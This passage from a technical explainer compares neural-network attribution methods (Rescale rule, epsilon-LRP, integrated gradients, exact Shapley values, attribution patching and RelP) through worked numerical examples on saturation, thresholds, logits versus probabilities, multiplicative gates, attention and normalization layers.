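Now let i₂ be 3 instead of 1. The output is still 1 and either input alone still produces it, so the Shapley values remain 1/2 each. But the sum inside the ReLU now falls from 1 to −3, which reduces the Rescale multiplier to 1/4.

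| | Input (1, 1) | Input (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Occlusion-1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Rescale rule | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 3/4 |
| RevealCancel rule | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 3/4 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 3/4 |
| Exact Shapley value | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

RevealCancel doesn't help, because both inputs lower the ReLU's sum and so belong to the same group. Integrated gradients gives the same result as the Rescale rule, as it does for any single unit.

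The Rescale rule does not show that the inputs can replace each other. With an input of (1, 99), it gives i₁ only 0.01, although i₁ could produce the whole output by itself. Suppose that either of two unpaid debts is enough to take an applicant's risk score to its maximum. The rule gives most of the credit to the larger debt, but paying off that debt would not lower the score unless the applicant also paid off part of the smaller one.

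### Slopes at a tanh unit

Saturation is gradual in smooth units, so the derivative shrinks without reaching zero. For a tanh unit whose sum is 0 at the baseline, the two slopes are:

| Sum z | Output | Slope from baseline to input | Derivative at input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.462 | 0.924 | 0.786 |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.762 | 0.420 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.332 | 0.0099 |
| 5 | 0.9999 | 0.200 | 0.0002 |

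If this unit's only input is a feature with a weight of 1 and a value of 3, gradient-times-input gives the feature 0.03, while the Rescale rule gives it 0.995, the true change in output. The gap widens with depth because the slopes multiply. With two such units in sequence, both at z = 3, the product of the derivatives is about 0.0001, while the product of the finite slopes is 0.11.

The Rescale slope is large only if the baseline lies outside the saturated range. If the sum is 2 at the baseline and 3 at the input, the slope is 0.03. This is correct, since the output rises only from 0.964 to 0.995, but a user who chose that baseline by accident might conclude that the feature is unimportant.

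### LRP with sigmoid and softplus units

Epsilon-LRP's slope, h(z)/z, equals the Rescale slope for a tanh unit with a reference sum of zero, so epsilon-LRP handles saturation equally well there. It fails for sigmoid and softplus units, which output 0.5 and about 0.69 when the sum z is zero, because dividing by a small z then gives a very large slope.

| Sum z | Sigmoid output | LRP slope h(z)/z | Derivative | Slope from z = 0 |
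|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.00005 | −0.000005 | 0.00005 | 0.05 |
| −0.01 | 0.4975 | −49.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.5025 | 50.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.10 | 0.00005 | 0.05 |

The LRP slope also changes sign at z = 0, although a sigmoid always increases. At z = −10, the slope is almost zero even though the unit's output is nearly 0.5 lower than at z = 0, because LRP distributes only the remaining output among the inputs.

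If a sigmoid unit adds two features with the values 2 and −1.99, their sum is 0.01 and the unit's output is 0.5025, compared with 0.5 for an all-zeros baseline.

| | x₁ = 2 | x₂ = −1.99 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-LRP, negligible ε | 100.5 | −100.0 | 0.5025 |
| Rescale rule | 0.500 | −0.498 | 0.0025 |
| Exact Shapley value | 0.382 | −0.379 | 0.0025 |

A ReLU with a pre-activation of 0.01 also outputs 0.01, so the small relevance cancels the small denominator and the slope does not become large. With a sigmoid, only ε limits the slope, and an ε of 0.001 still allows a slope of up to 500.

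Ancona and colleagues suspect that these large slopes are why epsilon-LRP failed on their sigmoid and softplus networks, where a few pixels received most of the relevance.

We can avoid the problem by replacing each sigmoid unit with tanh(z/2)/2 and moving the constant 1/2 into the biases of the next layer, since a sigmoid equals 1/2 + tanh(z/2)/2. The network still computes the same function, but the LRP slope at z = 0.01 falls from 50.25 to 0.25. The very large attributions therefore come from how the network is written, which is another example of epsilon-LRP's lack of implementation invariance.

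### The jump at a threshold

A ReLU with a negative bias outputs zero until its input passes a threshold. Shrikumar and colleagues use the unit ReLU(x − 10) with a baseline of zero. Its output is continuous, but its derivative jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 10, so the gradient-times-input attribution jumps from 0 to 10.

| x | Output | Gradient-times-input | Epsilon-LRP, ε = 0.1 | Rescale rule and Shapley value |
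|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10.1 | 0.1 | 10.1 | 5.05 | 0.1 |
| 11 | 1 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 19.8 | 10 |

Between the first two rows, x rises by 0.2 and the output by 0.1, but the gradient-times-input attribution rises by 10.1. The bias receives a balancing −10, which a heatmap of the features does not show. In epsilon-LRP, a larger ε turns the jump into a steep slope but leaves the attribution far too high. The same effect appeared in the 2017 DNA experiment, where gradient-times-input scores rose suddenly at a certain motif strength.

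Saturation can make a unit's inputs interchangeable, whereas a threshold can mean that the unit activates only when they are combined. For example, ReLU(i₁ + i₂ − 3) outputs 1 at the input (1, 3), but outputs 0 if either input is set to 0.

| | min(1, i₁ + i₂) | ReLU(i₁ + i₂ − 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Output with only i₁ switched | 1 | 0 |
| Output with only i₂ switched | 1 | 0 |
| Output with both switched | 1 | 1 |
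| Gradient-times-input | 0 and 0 | 1 and 3 |
| Occlusion-1 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Rescale rule | 1/4 and 3/4 | 1/4 and 3/4 |
| Exact Shapley value | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

The Rescale rule gives the same attributions in both cases because it uses only the weighted changes and the total change in output. The exact Shapley values correctly treat the inputs as equals, but they are also the same in both cases. Finding out whether one input is enough or both are necessary therefore requires looking at the interaction between them. The Harsanyi dividend of the pair, which measures this interaction, is −1 for the first unit and 1 for the second.

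### Explaining a score or a probability

Many classifiers end in a function that saturates. For a yes-or-no question, a sigmoid turns the final score into a probability. For several classes, a softmax takes one score per class, z₁, …, zₙ, and gives class c the probability

p_c = exp(z_c) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)].

The scores before the sigmoid or softmax are called logits. We can attribute either the logit or the probability to the features, and Shrikumar and colleagues recommend the logit.

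In their example, the logit is x₁ + x₂, the baseline is zero and the output is a sigmoid. At the baseline, the probability is 0.5. At the input (50, 0), it is almost exactly 1, so x₁ gets 0.5 and x₂ gets 0. At (100, 100), it is again almost exactly 1, and each feature gets 0.25. The contribution of x₁ to the logit has doubled from 50 to 100, but its contribution to the probability has halved, so comparing attributions between inputs is misleading.

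The Rescale rule's halved attributions equal the exact Shapley values for the probability, so the halving is not an error of the rule. Either feature alone takes the probability almost to 1, so attributions that describe the probability correctly can't show how much evidence the two features provide together.

The effect on gradient methods is worse, because their attributions can vanish altogether. By the chain rule, the gradient of any output with respect to a feature contains the derivative of that output with respect to the logits. For the target class's own logit, these derivatives are:

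| Output to explain | Derivative | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, p | p(1 − p) | 0.25 | 0.0099 |
| Log-probability, log p | 1 − p | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)] | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logit | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first two rows, the explanation becomes weaker as the model becomes more confident. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) finds the same problem when tracing a language model's predictions back to its training data. The gradient of the usual training loss, −log p, can vanish for tokens that the model predicts confidently. The paper shows that the gradient of the log-odds with respect to the logits does not vanish. *GAUGE* (2026) uses the logit itself to rank evidence in classifiers that combine several types of data, and *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses it for next-word predictions.

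However, a single logit says nothing about the other classes. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the softmax probabilities unchanged, so a feature that does this has no effect on the prediction but still receives credit. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore subtract the feature's average contribution over all n classes:

C′(x, c) = C(x, c) − (1/n) · [C(x, 1) + … + C(x, n)],

where C(x, c) is the contribution of feature x to the logit of class c. If a patch of fur contributes 4 to "cat", 4 to "dog" and −2 to "car", the average is 2 and the adjusted contributions are 2, 2 and −4. If it contributes 4 to all three, it gets 0 for each.

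The adjustment matters a good deal in language models. According to *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026), GPT-2's logit for the target word is typically around −100. LRP relevance sums to the value it explains, so relevance for the raw logit would mostly explain this arbitrary offset. The paper subtracts the average logit over the vocabulary, which amounts to the same adjustment. Where there is an obvious alternative word, it uses the difference between the two words' logits instead.

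The average weights every class equally, however unlikely the class is. With 1,000 classes, fur that contributes 4 to "cat", 4 to "dog" and nothing to the rest has an average contribution of 0.008. Subtracting that average leaves a contribution of 3.992 to "cat", even if cat and dog are the only plausible classes. The fur's contribution to the difference between the "cat" and "dog" logits would be 0.

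*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) shows that explaining either the logit or the softmax output can fail on real photographs. It applies Grad-CAM, which makes heatmaps from the gradients at a late layer, to the image classifier ResNet-18. For a photograph of a cat and a boxer dog, the heatmap for the "tiger cat" logit highlighted the dog, while the softmax heatmap highlighted the cat. For a photograph of an axolotl, which the network identified with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, the logit heatmap highlighted the animal but the softmax heatmap did not. The paper proposes explaining the sum of the logit and the log-probability, which worked on both photographs. The log-probability accounts for competing classes, and the logit keeps the gradient from vanishing.

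### Saturation in trained networks

Saturation remains inside the network after the softmax is removed. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured it in three ImageNet classifiers. They moved along a straight line from a grey image to each of 2,500 photographs and recorded the point at which the correct class's logit had made 90% of its total change.

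| | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the path needed for 90% of the change | 28% | 38% | 49% |
| Size of attributions from the rest of the path, relative to the first part | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

On average, at least half of the path was therefore saturated. The gradients in the saturated part were smaller but did not vanish, and they added up to larger attributions than those from the first part of the path. Because the saturated part's attributions accounted for only a tenth of the change in output, most of them must have cancelled out. They also looked noisier and were worse at identifying the pixels whose removal changed the output. Gradient-times-input uses the gradient at the photograph itself, which is at the saturated end of the path. In networks like these, saturation is therefore more likely to produce noisy attributions than the zeros seen in the two-input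 example.

In language models, researchers have mostly studied the effect on internal components. The standard technique of attribution patching compares two similar prompts and estimates the effect of replacing one component's activation on the first prompt with its activation on the second. It multiplies the change in activation by the gradient, which is gradient times input difference applied inside the network. *EAP-GP* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) examined one connection in GPT-2 and found that the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path between the two activations. Averaging the gradient along a straight path therefore only partly solves the problem. The paper instead used a path that follows the model's gradients to avoid the flat parts, which improved the faithfulness of the identified circuits by up to 17.7%.

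*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports the broadest measurements. It compares the estimates with the effects of actual replacements on 14 combinations of model and task, using models with up to 9 billion parameters. For the five most influential components, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. On a factual recall task, it was 53% for Llama-3.1-8B and 61% for Gemma-2-9B. Averaging the gradient over ten points reduced the error from 18% to 3% on one GPT-2 task, but only from 69% to 64% on a factual task with Pythia-410M.

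These errors include the effects of every kind of curvature, not just saturation. Zhang and Wang also found that the curvature of a unit's own activation function was almost uncorrelated with the curvature of the whole network's response, which caused most of the error. Checking individual units for saturation would therefore not show which estimates to distrust. Measuring a few components exactly may be more practical. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that four components accounted for 80% of the error in a GPT-2 example. On a single prompt, many components' errors had the same sign, so the typical error in a small sample could be used to correct the rest.

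Replacing one component at a time is also an imperfect standard because, like Occlusion-1, it gives no credit to components that can substitute for each other. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) compared gradients with the effects of removing components from transformers. The rank correlation was 0.72 for a model that reverses sequences but 0.27 for one that sorts them, a difference the paper connects with redundancy between layers. Gradients and removal can both miss redundant components.

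Thresholds can also cause attributions to miss the effects of features in small networks. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a unit that estimates heart attack risk as ReLU(0.9x₁ − x₂). x₁ is 1 if the patient has chest pain, and x₂ is 1 if the pain gets worse with breathing and movement, which makes a heart attack less likely. When both symptoms are present, the sum is −0.1, so the unit outputs 0. With an all-zeros baseline, the Rescale rule and the gradient methods assign 0 to both symptoms, although their exact Shapley values are 0.45 and −0.45.

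Dejl and colleagues found that an average of 49% of neurons in fully connected networks were involved in conflicts of this kind that gradient-based methods neglect. They also tested, on networks trained on seven tabular datasets, how well attributions predict the change in output when the inputs are perturbed. With small perturbations, the Rescale rule's error was 1.5% to 6.5% lower than that of gradient-times-input on five datasets, the same on one and very slightly higher on the other. The improvement may be small because the Rescale rule, like the gradient, assigns no attribution to the inputs of a unit that is off in both runs.

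## What is lost where inputs are multiplied

DeepLIFT's Linear and Rescale rules cover weighted sums and functions of a single input. Many networks also multiply one activation by another, so the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. Without a rule for products, DeepLIFT does not satisfy even the efficiency axiom.

### Where products occur

An LSTM reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory c, which it updates with

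c_t = f_t · c_{t−1} + i_t · g_t.

Here g_t is new content computed from the current input. The gates f_t and i_t are sigmoid units with outputs between 0 and 1. They control how much of the old memory is kept and how much new content is added. Another gate multiplies the memory on its way to the output.

A transformer's attention layer multiplies twice. For each token, it computes a query, a key and a value, each a weighted sum of the token's activations. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key gives a score, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights A. The layer then multiplies these weights by the values V and outputs AV.

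Normalization layers divide each activation by a measure of the overall size of the activations, such as their root mean square. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 also contain gated layers, which multiply two weighted sums of the same activations after passing one of the sums through a smooth activation function. Gemma 2 uses GELU, while Llama and Qwen2 use SiLU, which multiplies its input by the sigmoid of that input.

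### Counting the same change twice

Ancona and colleagues use the function ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂) to show that DeepLIFT can violate efficiency. At the input (3, 2), both factors are 2, so the output is 4. At the all-zeros baseline, both factors are 0.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Rescale slopes, ordinary derivative at the product | 4 | 4 | 8 |
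| Integrated gradients | 8/3 | 4/3 | 4 |
| Exact Shapley value | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The derivative of a product with respect to one factor is the other factor, which is 2 here. The Rescale multiplier of ReLU(x₁ − 1) is 2/3, because the ReLU's input rises from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2. The second row therefore gives x₁ an attribution of 3 × 2/3 × 2 = 4. The multiplier for x₂ is 1, so its attribution is 2 × 1 × 2 = 4. The exact Shapley values are 2 each, because the output stays at 0 until both features have changed from their baseline values.

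To find the size of the error, write a and b for the factors, a⁰ and b⁰ for their baseline values, and Δa and Δb for the changes. The ordinary derivatives give the factors b·Δa and a·Δb, but the true change in the product is

ab − a⁰b⁰ = b·Δa + a·Δb − Δa·Δb.

The derivatives therefore count Δa·Δb twice. In the example this is 2 × 2 = 4, exactly the excess in the second row.

The excess can also compound with depth. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* points out that gradient-times-input doubles a path's attribution each time the path passes through a gated layer. A path through ten such layers would get 1,024 times its correct weight, while a path that bypasses them would be weighted correctly. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT failed to produce meaningful results on recurrent networks with gates, which is why the LSTM was the exception in their Sensitivity-n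 experiments.

### An exact rule for two factors

We can repair DeepLIFT by treating the two factors as players in a game. If a switches first, b is still at its baseline value and the product changes by Δa·b⁰. If a switches second, the product changes by Δa·b. Averaging the two orders gives

φ(a) = Δa · (b + b⁰)/2
φ(b) = Δb · (a + a⁰)/2.

Each factor's attribution is its own change times the average of the other factor's actual and baseline values. These are the exact two-player Shapley values, so they add up to ab − a⁰b⁰. In the example, both multipliers fall from 2 to 1, and each attribution becomes 2.

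The rule is still exact if the factors are weighted sums of many features, even if the same features appear in both. Suppose feature i contributes αᵢ to Δa and βᵢ to Δb. Every other feature has already switched in half of the orders, so just before feature i switches, the average value of a is a⁰ + (Δa − αᵢ)/2, and the average value of b is b⁰ + (Δb − βᵢ)/2. Switching the feature changes the product by αᵢb + βᵢa + αᵢβᵢ, with a and b at their values just before the switch. Substituting the averages cancels αᵢβᵢ and leaves

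φᵢ = αᵢ · (b + b⁰)/2 + βᵢ · (a + a⁰)/2,

which is what chaining the symmetric rule with the Linear rule gives. Attention scores have this form, so the rule attributes them exactly to the activations entering the layer. It stops being exact when the softmax and the multiplication by the values follow.

### Products in Captum and SHAP

Captum now applies the symmetric rule when a model multiplies or divides two tensors that both depend on the input. According to a comment in its code, SHAP's DeepExplainer uses the same split. For the quotient a/b, averaging over the two orders assigns Δa · (1/b + 1/b⁰)/2 to the numerator and the rest of the change in the quotient to the denominator. For matrix multiplication, Captum multiplies each matrix's change by the average of the other matrix's actual and baseline values. Each entry of an attention layer's output AV is a sum of products of one weight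 and one value, so this rule gives exact Shapley values even if every entry of both matrices is a separate player.

Captum breaks a softmax into subtracting the largest score, taking exponentials, adding them up and dividing. It uses one of its existing rules for the exponentials and another for the division. It also has Rescale rules for squares and inverse square roots, which many normalization layers use.

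Captum has no special rule for SiLU, PyTorch's built-in layer normalization, products written with the einsum function, or attention computed in a single fused call, so these operations keep their ordinary gradients. An attention layer written with einsum can therefore get different attributions from the same layer written with ordinary matrix multiplication, and only the matrix multiplication version avoids double counting. Captum also can't reach the sigmoid and tanh units inside PyTorch's built-in LSTM, so its documentation recommends a custom LSTM that exposes them.

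*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) argues for the same approach in LRP software. New architectures keep introducing new kinds of layer, but most of these layers combine the same elementary operations, so a library that defines rules for the operations needs to define each rule only once. However, rules that are exact for each operation in a layer can still give a poor result for the whole layer.

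### Three or more factors

Suppose the model computes x₁x₂x₃, every factor equals 1, and the baseline is all zeros. The output stays at 0 until all three features have switched from 0 to 1, so each feature's exact Shapley value is 1/3. But a computer multiplies two numbers at a time, and the symmetric rule's attributions depend on the order of multiplication.

| Order of multiplication | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
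|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁x₂)x₃ | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| x₁(x₂x₃) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Exact Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

In the first row, the outer multiplication splits the output equally between x₃ and the product x₁x₂. The inner multiplication then divides the product's half between x₁ and x₂. The same error occurs in DeepSHAP's chained components, where several features share the credit of a single player.

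With other inputs and baselines, x₃ in the first row gets Δx₁Δx₂Δx₃/6 too much, and x₁ and x₂ each get half that amount too little. Halving all three changes divides the error by eight, so the rule works well for small changes. The rule becomes less accurate as the number of factors grows. If a network multiplies ten factors from left to right, with every factor going from 0 to 1, the last gets 1/2 and the first two get 1/512 each, while the correct value for every factor is 1/10. The error also depends on the order of multiplication. Multiplying four such factors as (x₁x₂)(x₃x₄) gives each the correct 1/4.

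### Normalization layers

A more serious problem arises with a normalization layer that divides by the root mean square. Suppose the layer receives the activations 3 and 4, the baseline activations are both 0, and we want to explain the first output. The mean of the squares is 12.5, so the output is 3/√12.5 = 0.849. The layer also adds a small constant, here 0.00001, to the mean before taking the root, to avoid dividing by zero.

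| Method | Activation of 3 | Activation of 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | 0.54 | −0.54 | 0 |
| Denominator held constant | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Captum's rules for the separate operations | 304.2 | −303.3 | 0.85 |
| Exact Shapley value | 1.13 | −0.28 | 0.85 |

Gradient-times-input sums to 0 because multiplying all the activations by the same number leaves the output almost unchanged. The terms also cancel for any quantity computed after the layer, unless part of the signal bypasses it.

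The third row shows the result if a programmer writes the layer as a square, a mean, an inverse square root and a product. The inverse square root is 1/√0.00001, or about 316, at the baseline and 0.28 at the input. The symmetric rule averages these two values, which gives the activation of 3 a direct contribution of about 475. The fall in the inverse square root contributes about −474, which the remaining rules divide between the two activations. These contributions nearly cancel when added, but the individual attributions are hundreds of times too large.

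The exact Shapley values don't explode because they are computed by comparing outputs of the whole layer, which never exceed 1.42 for these mixed inputs. A baseline with activations of ordinary size would also prevent the problem. An all-zeros baseline is therefore a dangerous default for a network that normalizes its activations, even with rules that are exact for every product.

LRP for transformers usually holds the denominator constant, as in the second row. This preserves the sum and keeps the attributions at a reasonable size, but it ignores that the second activation lowers the first output by enlarging the denominator.

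### LRP rules for gates and attention

LRP has no explicit baseline, so it needs another way to divide the relevance of a product. Suppose a gate with value 0.9 multiplies a signal with value 2, giving 1.8. For comparison with DeepLIFT, let the gate's baseline be 0.5 and the signal's be 0.

| Rule | Gate | Signal | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary derivative times change | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Symmetric rule (exact Shapley value) | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
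| LRP, equal splitting | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| LRP, all relevance to the signal | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Both LRP rules give exact Shapley values for some baseline. Splitting relevance equally between the gate and the signal is exact if both have a baseline of 0, and giving it all to the signal is exact if the signal's baseline is 0 and the gate's baseline is its actual value. A sigmoid gate never outputs exactly 0, and attention weights sum to 1, so they cannot all be 0. Equal splitting therefore corresponds to a baseline that these layers cannot produce.

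Leila Arras and co-workers proposed giving all the relevance to the signal in LSTMs, reasoning that the gate has already determined how much of the signal gets through in the forward pass. The case is strongest for long sequences. Suppose an LSTM stores a word for ten steps with its forget gate almost fully open. Equal splitting gives the gate half of the relevance at every step, so only 1/1,024 of it reaches the stored word. With the signal rule, the word keeps all of it. DeepLIFT's symmetric rule gives nearly the same result as the signal rule if the gate was equally open at the baseline.

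The signal rule fails when a word acts through the gate. If "not" changes a prediction only by closing a gate on a later word, the rule assigns it no relevance, although removing the word would change the output.

Ali and colleagues made a similar choice for attention in 2022. Their method, later called CP-LRP, holds the attention weights constant and sends all the relevance through the values. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues explain in *RelP* (2025) that an attention layer's output depends on its input both directly, through the values, and indirectly, through the weights. Correlations between the two can stop the relevance from adding up, so CP-LRP makes the layer linear by holding the weights constant.

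AttnLRP, from 2024, instead splits the relevance equally between the attention weights and the values. Its developers objected that CP-LRP ignores how the network decides where to attend. AttnLRP sends the weights' half back through the softmax and then splits it equally again between queries and keys. Arras and colleagues show that its softmax rule is simply ordinary gradient-times-input. For a score zᵢ with attention weight pᵢ and incoming relevance Rᵢ, the rule gives

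zᵢ · (Rᵢ − pᵢ · Σⱼ Rⱼ).

This makes the method easy to program, because only the products, normalization layers and activation functions need modified gradients. But the rule does not always preserve the total relevance. If all the scores are 0, it passes back nothing, so the half that went to the attention weights is lost.

### Comparing the attention rules

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that AttnLRP's equal splitting violates implementation invariance. The proof uses x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. If the network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, equal splitting first gives 12 each to x₃ and x₁x₂, then divides the 12 for x₁x₂ into 6 each for x₁ and x₂. If it computes x₁(x₂x₃), x₁ gets 12 and the others get 6 each. The function and its gradients are the same in both cases. The exact Shapley values are 8 each.

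A similar choice of order exists in linear attention, a simplified form of attention without a softmax. A network can compute either (QKᵀ)V or Q(KᵀV), where Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, and the results are equal. You et al. built both versions with shared weights and trained them on handwritten digits reduced to 14 by 14 pixels. Both reached about 85% accuracy. The two networks' AttnLRP attributions had a correlation of only 0.79, while integrated gradients gave identical results for both.

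They also compared each method with leave-one-out, also called Occlusion-1. The correlation was 0.07 for AttnLRP on one network and −0.07 on the other, but integrated gradients did worse, at −0.37. Implementation invariance therefore does not guarantee agreement with leave-one-out. Standard attention has a softmax between its two products, which prevents this reordering, so the experiment doesn't show how much the problem matters in ordinary transformers.

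You et al. compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP on two versions of BERT, trained to classify the sentiment of short sentences (SST) and film reviews (IMDB). They measured how well each method's scores correlated with leave-one-out scores, which they obtained by masking one token at a time. On SST, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP, 0.22 for AttnLRP and −0.05 for integrated gradients. On IMDB, the two LRP methods were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25.

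To find out which layers caused the difference, they started from AttnLRP and held the attention weights constant in some of BERT's 12 layers.

| Layers with constant attention weights | Correlation on SST | Correlation on IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| First 6 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| First 9 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Last 2 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Last 3 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Last 6 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
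| All 12 (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.26 |

On SST, changing only the last six layers worked better than changing all twelve. Changing the tenth layer alone raised the correlation to 0.32, the largest effect of any single layer. You et al. conclude that the softmax rule does the most damage in the middle and later layers. The IMDB results support this only for the middle layers, since changing the last two or three layers lowered the correlation.

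They suggest two reasons for the damage. One is that a softmax produces nonzero attention weights even when all the scores are equal, so LRP spreads relevance over tokens that provide no evidence. This seems doubtful for scores near zero, because the rule multiplies by the score and so returns almost nothing. The other is that the softmax rule uses the slope at the actual scores. If several scores are large and similar, this slope poorly predicts the effect of removing a token completely.

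A test that removed many tokens gave a different ranking. You et al. removed tokens from most to least relevant and then in the reverse order, and measured how much the effect on the prediction differed between the two orders. A larger difference means the attributions separate important tokens from unimportant ones more clearly.

| | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.79 | 6.75 |
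| Leave-one-out | 0.78 | 3.14 |

AttnLRP did slightly better on SST, and CP-LRP did slightly better on IMDB. Leave-one-out did worst on both, which is a reason not to treat agreement with it as decisive. Leave-one-out also counts an interaction once for each feature involved, so for x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4) its attributions sum to 72 instead of 24. Neither experiment shows which attention rule is closer to the Shapley values.

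### Modified gradients inside language models

Researchers now use these LRP rules to estimate the effects of components inside language models. Attribution patching multiplies the change in a component's activation by the ordinary gradient. Jafari and colleagues' relevance patching (RelP) only replaces that gradient with a slope computed using LRP, and it still needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

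The RelP experiments held the denominators of the normalization layers constant and used epsilon-LRP's slope, h(z)/z, for GELU and SiLU. In models with gated layers, they also applied the equal-splitting rule by halving the gradient through the product. They used no special rule for attention.

They tested it on sentences such as "When B and A went to the shop, B gave a drink to A", where the model has to predict the final name. They made 100 pairs of prompts by swapping the two names' roles. For each component, they compared the estimate with the result of activation patching, which replaces the activation and runs the model again. The table gives the correlations with activation patching, first for attribution patching and then for RelP. The residual stream is the running sum of the outputs of all layers so far, and the MLP is the part of each layer that follows attention.

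| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.97 | 0.72 → 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |

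Across the eight models, RelP had the higher correlation in 23 of 24 comparisons. The exception was the attention outputs of GPT-2 small. In most models, the improvement was smallest for attention outputs. The correlations were lowest for Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested.

GPT-2 and Pythia have no gated layers, so their improvement must come from the treatment of normalization and activation functions. The experiments do not test the halving rule separately, and it is doubtful here because halving the gradient is correct for a baseline of zero, while patching compares two real prompts. Suppose both factors of a product are 2 on the original prompt and 3 on the other. The product rises by 5, but the ordinary gradient on the original prompt predicts 4, and the halved gradient predicts 2. The symmetric rule, which uses the average of the two runs, gives exactly 5. A uniform error would not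 affect the correlations, but paths from different components pass through different numbers of gated layers, so halving can distort the components' ranking.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* also holds the attention weights constant. It used RelP on Llama 3.1 8B to find the neurons responsible for subject-verb agreement. The researchers kept the highest-scoring neurons, replaced all the others with their average activations, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb form remained. About 200 neurons preserved nearly all of it. Integrated gradients needed more neurons, and took ten backward passes where RelP took one.

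RelP also did better than integrated gradients when the baseline was zero instead of a second prompt. The halving rule is better justified with a zero baseline because, once the sigmoid factor in SiLU is held constant, a gated layer multiplies two weighted sums, and halving its gradient gives that simplified layer's exact Shapley values.

The advantage was smaller on a standard benchmark for finding connections between whole attention heads and MLPs. The score measures how far a partial network's behaviour is from the full model's, so lower is better. RelP and ordinary attribution patching both averaged 0.08, compared with 0.10 for the better version of integrated gradients and 0.74 for random choices. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also uses RelP with the halving rule, but takes the slopes from the altered prompt instead of the original.

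### What a check of the sum can detect

Software can test efficiency by comparing the sum of the attributions with the change in output. SHAP does this by default. Captum returns the difference, called the convergence delta, only if the user requests it. tangermeme calculates it automatically and warns the user if it is too large.

The check can detect double counting. For a single product, the gap is Δa·Δb, which is zero only when at least one factor has not changed, and then the ordinary derivative is correct. The check can also reveal a missing operation. In tangermeme's GATA2 example, the missing operation multiplied each of the network's logits by its softmax probability. The attributions highlighted a weak version of the protein's motif, although the predicted binding profile showed no clear peak there. After tangermeme's developers added the operation to the list, the motif disappeared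 from the attributions. The version of Captum they tested gave the uncorrected attributions without a warning.

A large gap does not always mean that the attributions are wrong. Captum applies any custom adjustment before it calculates the sum. In one test with a standard adjustment for DNA, this produced gaps of 2.3 to 3.8 even though the unadjusted attributions were correct. Rounding also affects the gap. On a graphics processor, tangermeme's gaps rose from about 10⁻⁷ to as much as 10⁻⁴, while 64-bit numbers reduced them to about 10⁻¹⁶. The tangermeme documentation suggests that a missing operation usually produces gaps above 0.01.

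A correct sum does not show whether the method divided it correctly. The three-factor product passes the check with attributions of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and the normalization layer passes with 304.2 and −303.3. Captum's treatment of the softmax can fail the check for one input and pass it with a worse result for an almost identical one. Suppose two logits are both 0 at the baseline and we explain the first class's probability. If the second logit rises to 2, this probability falls from 0.5 to 0.119.

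| Actual logits | Captum's rules | Exact Shapley value | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | 0 and 0 | 0 and −0.381 | Fails |
| (0.001, 2) | −0.381 and 0 | 0.0002 and −0.381 | Passes |

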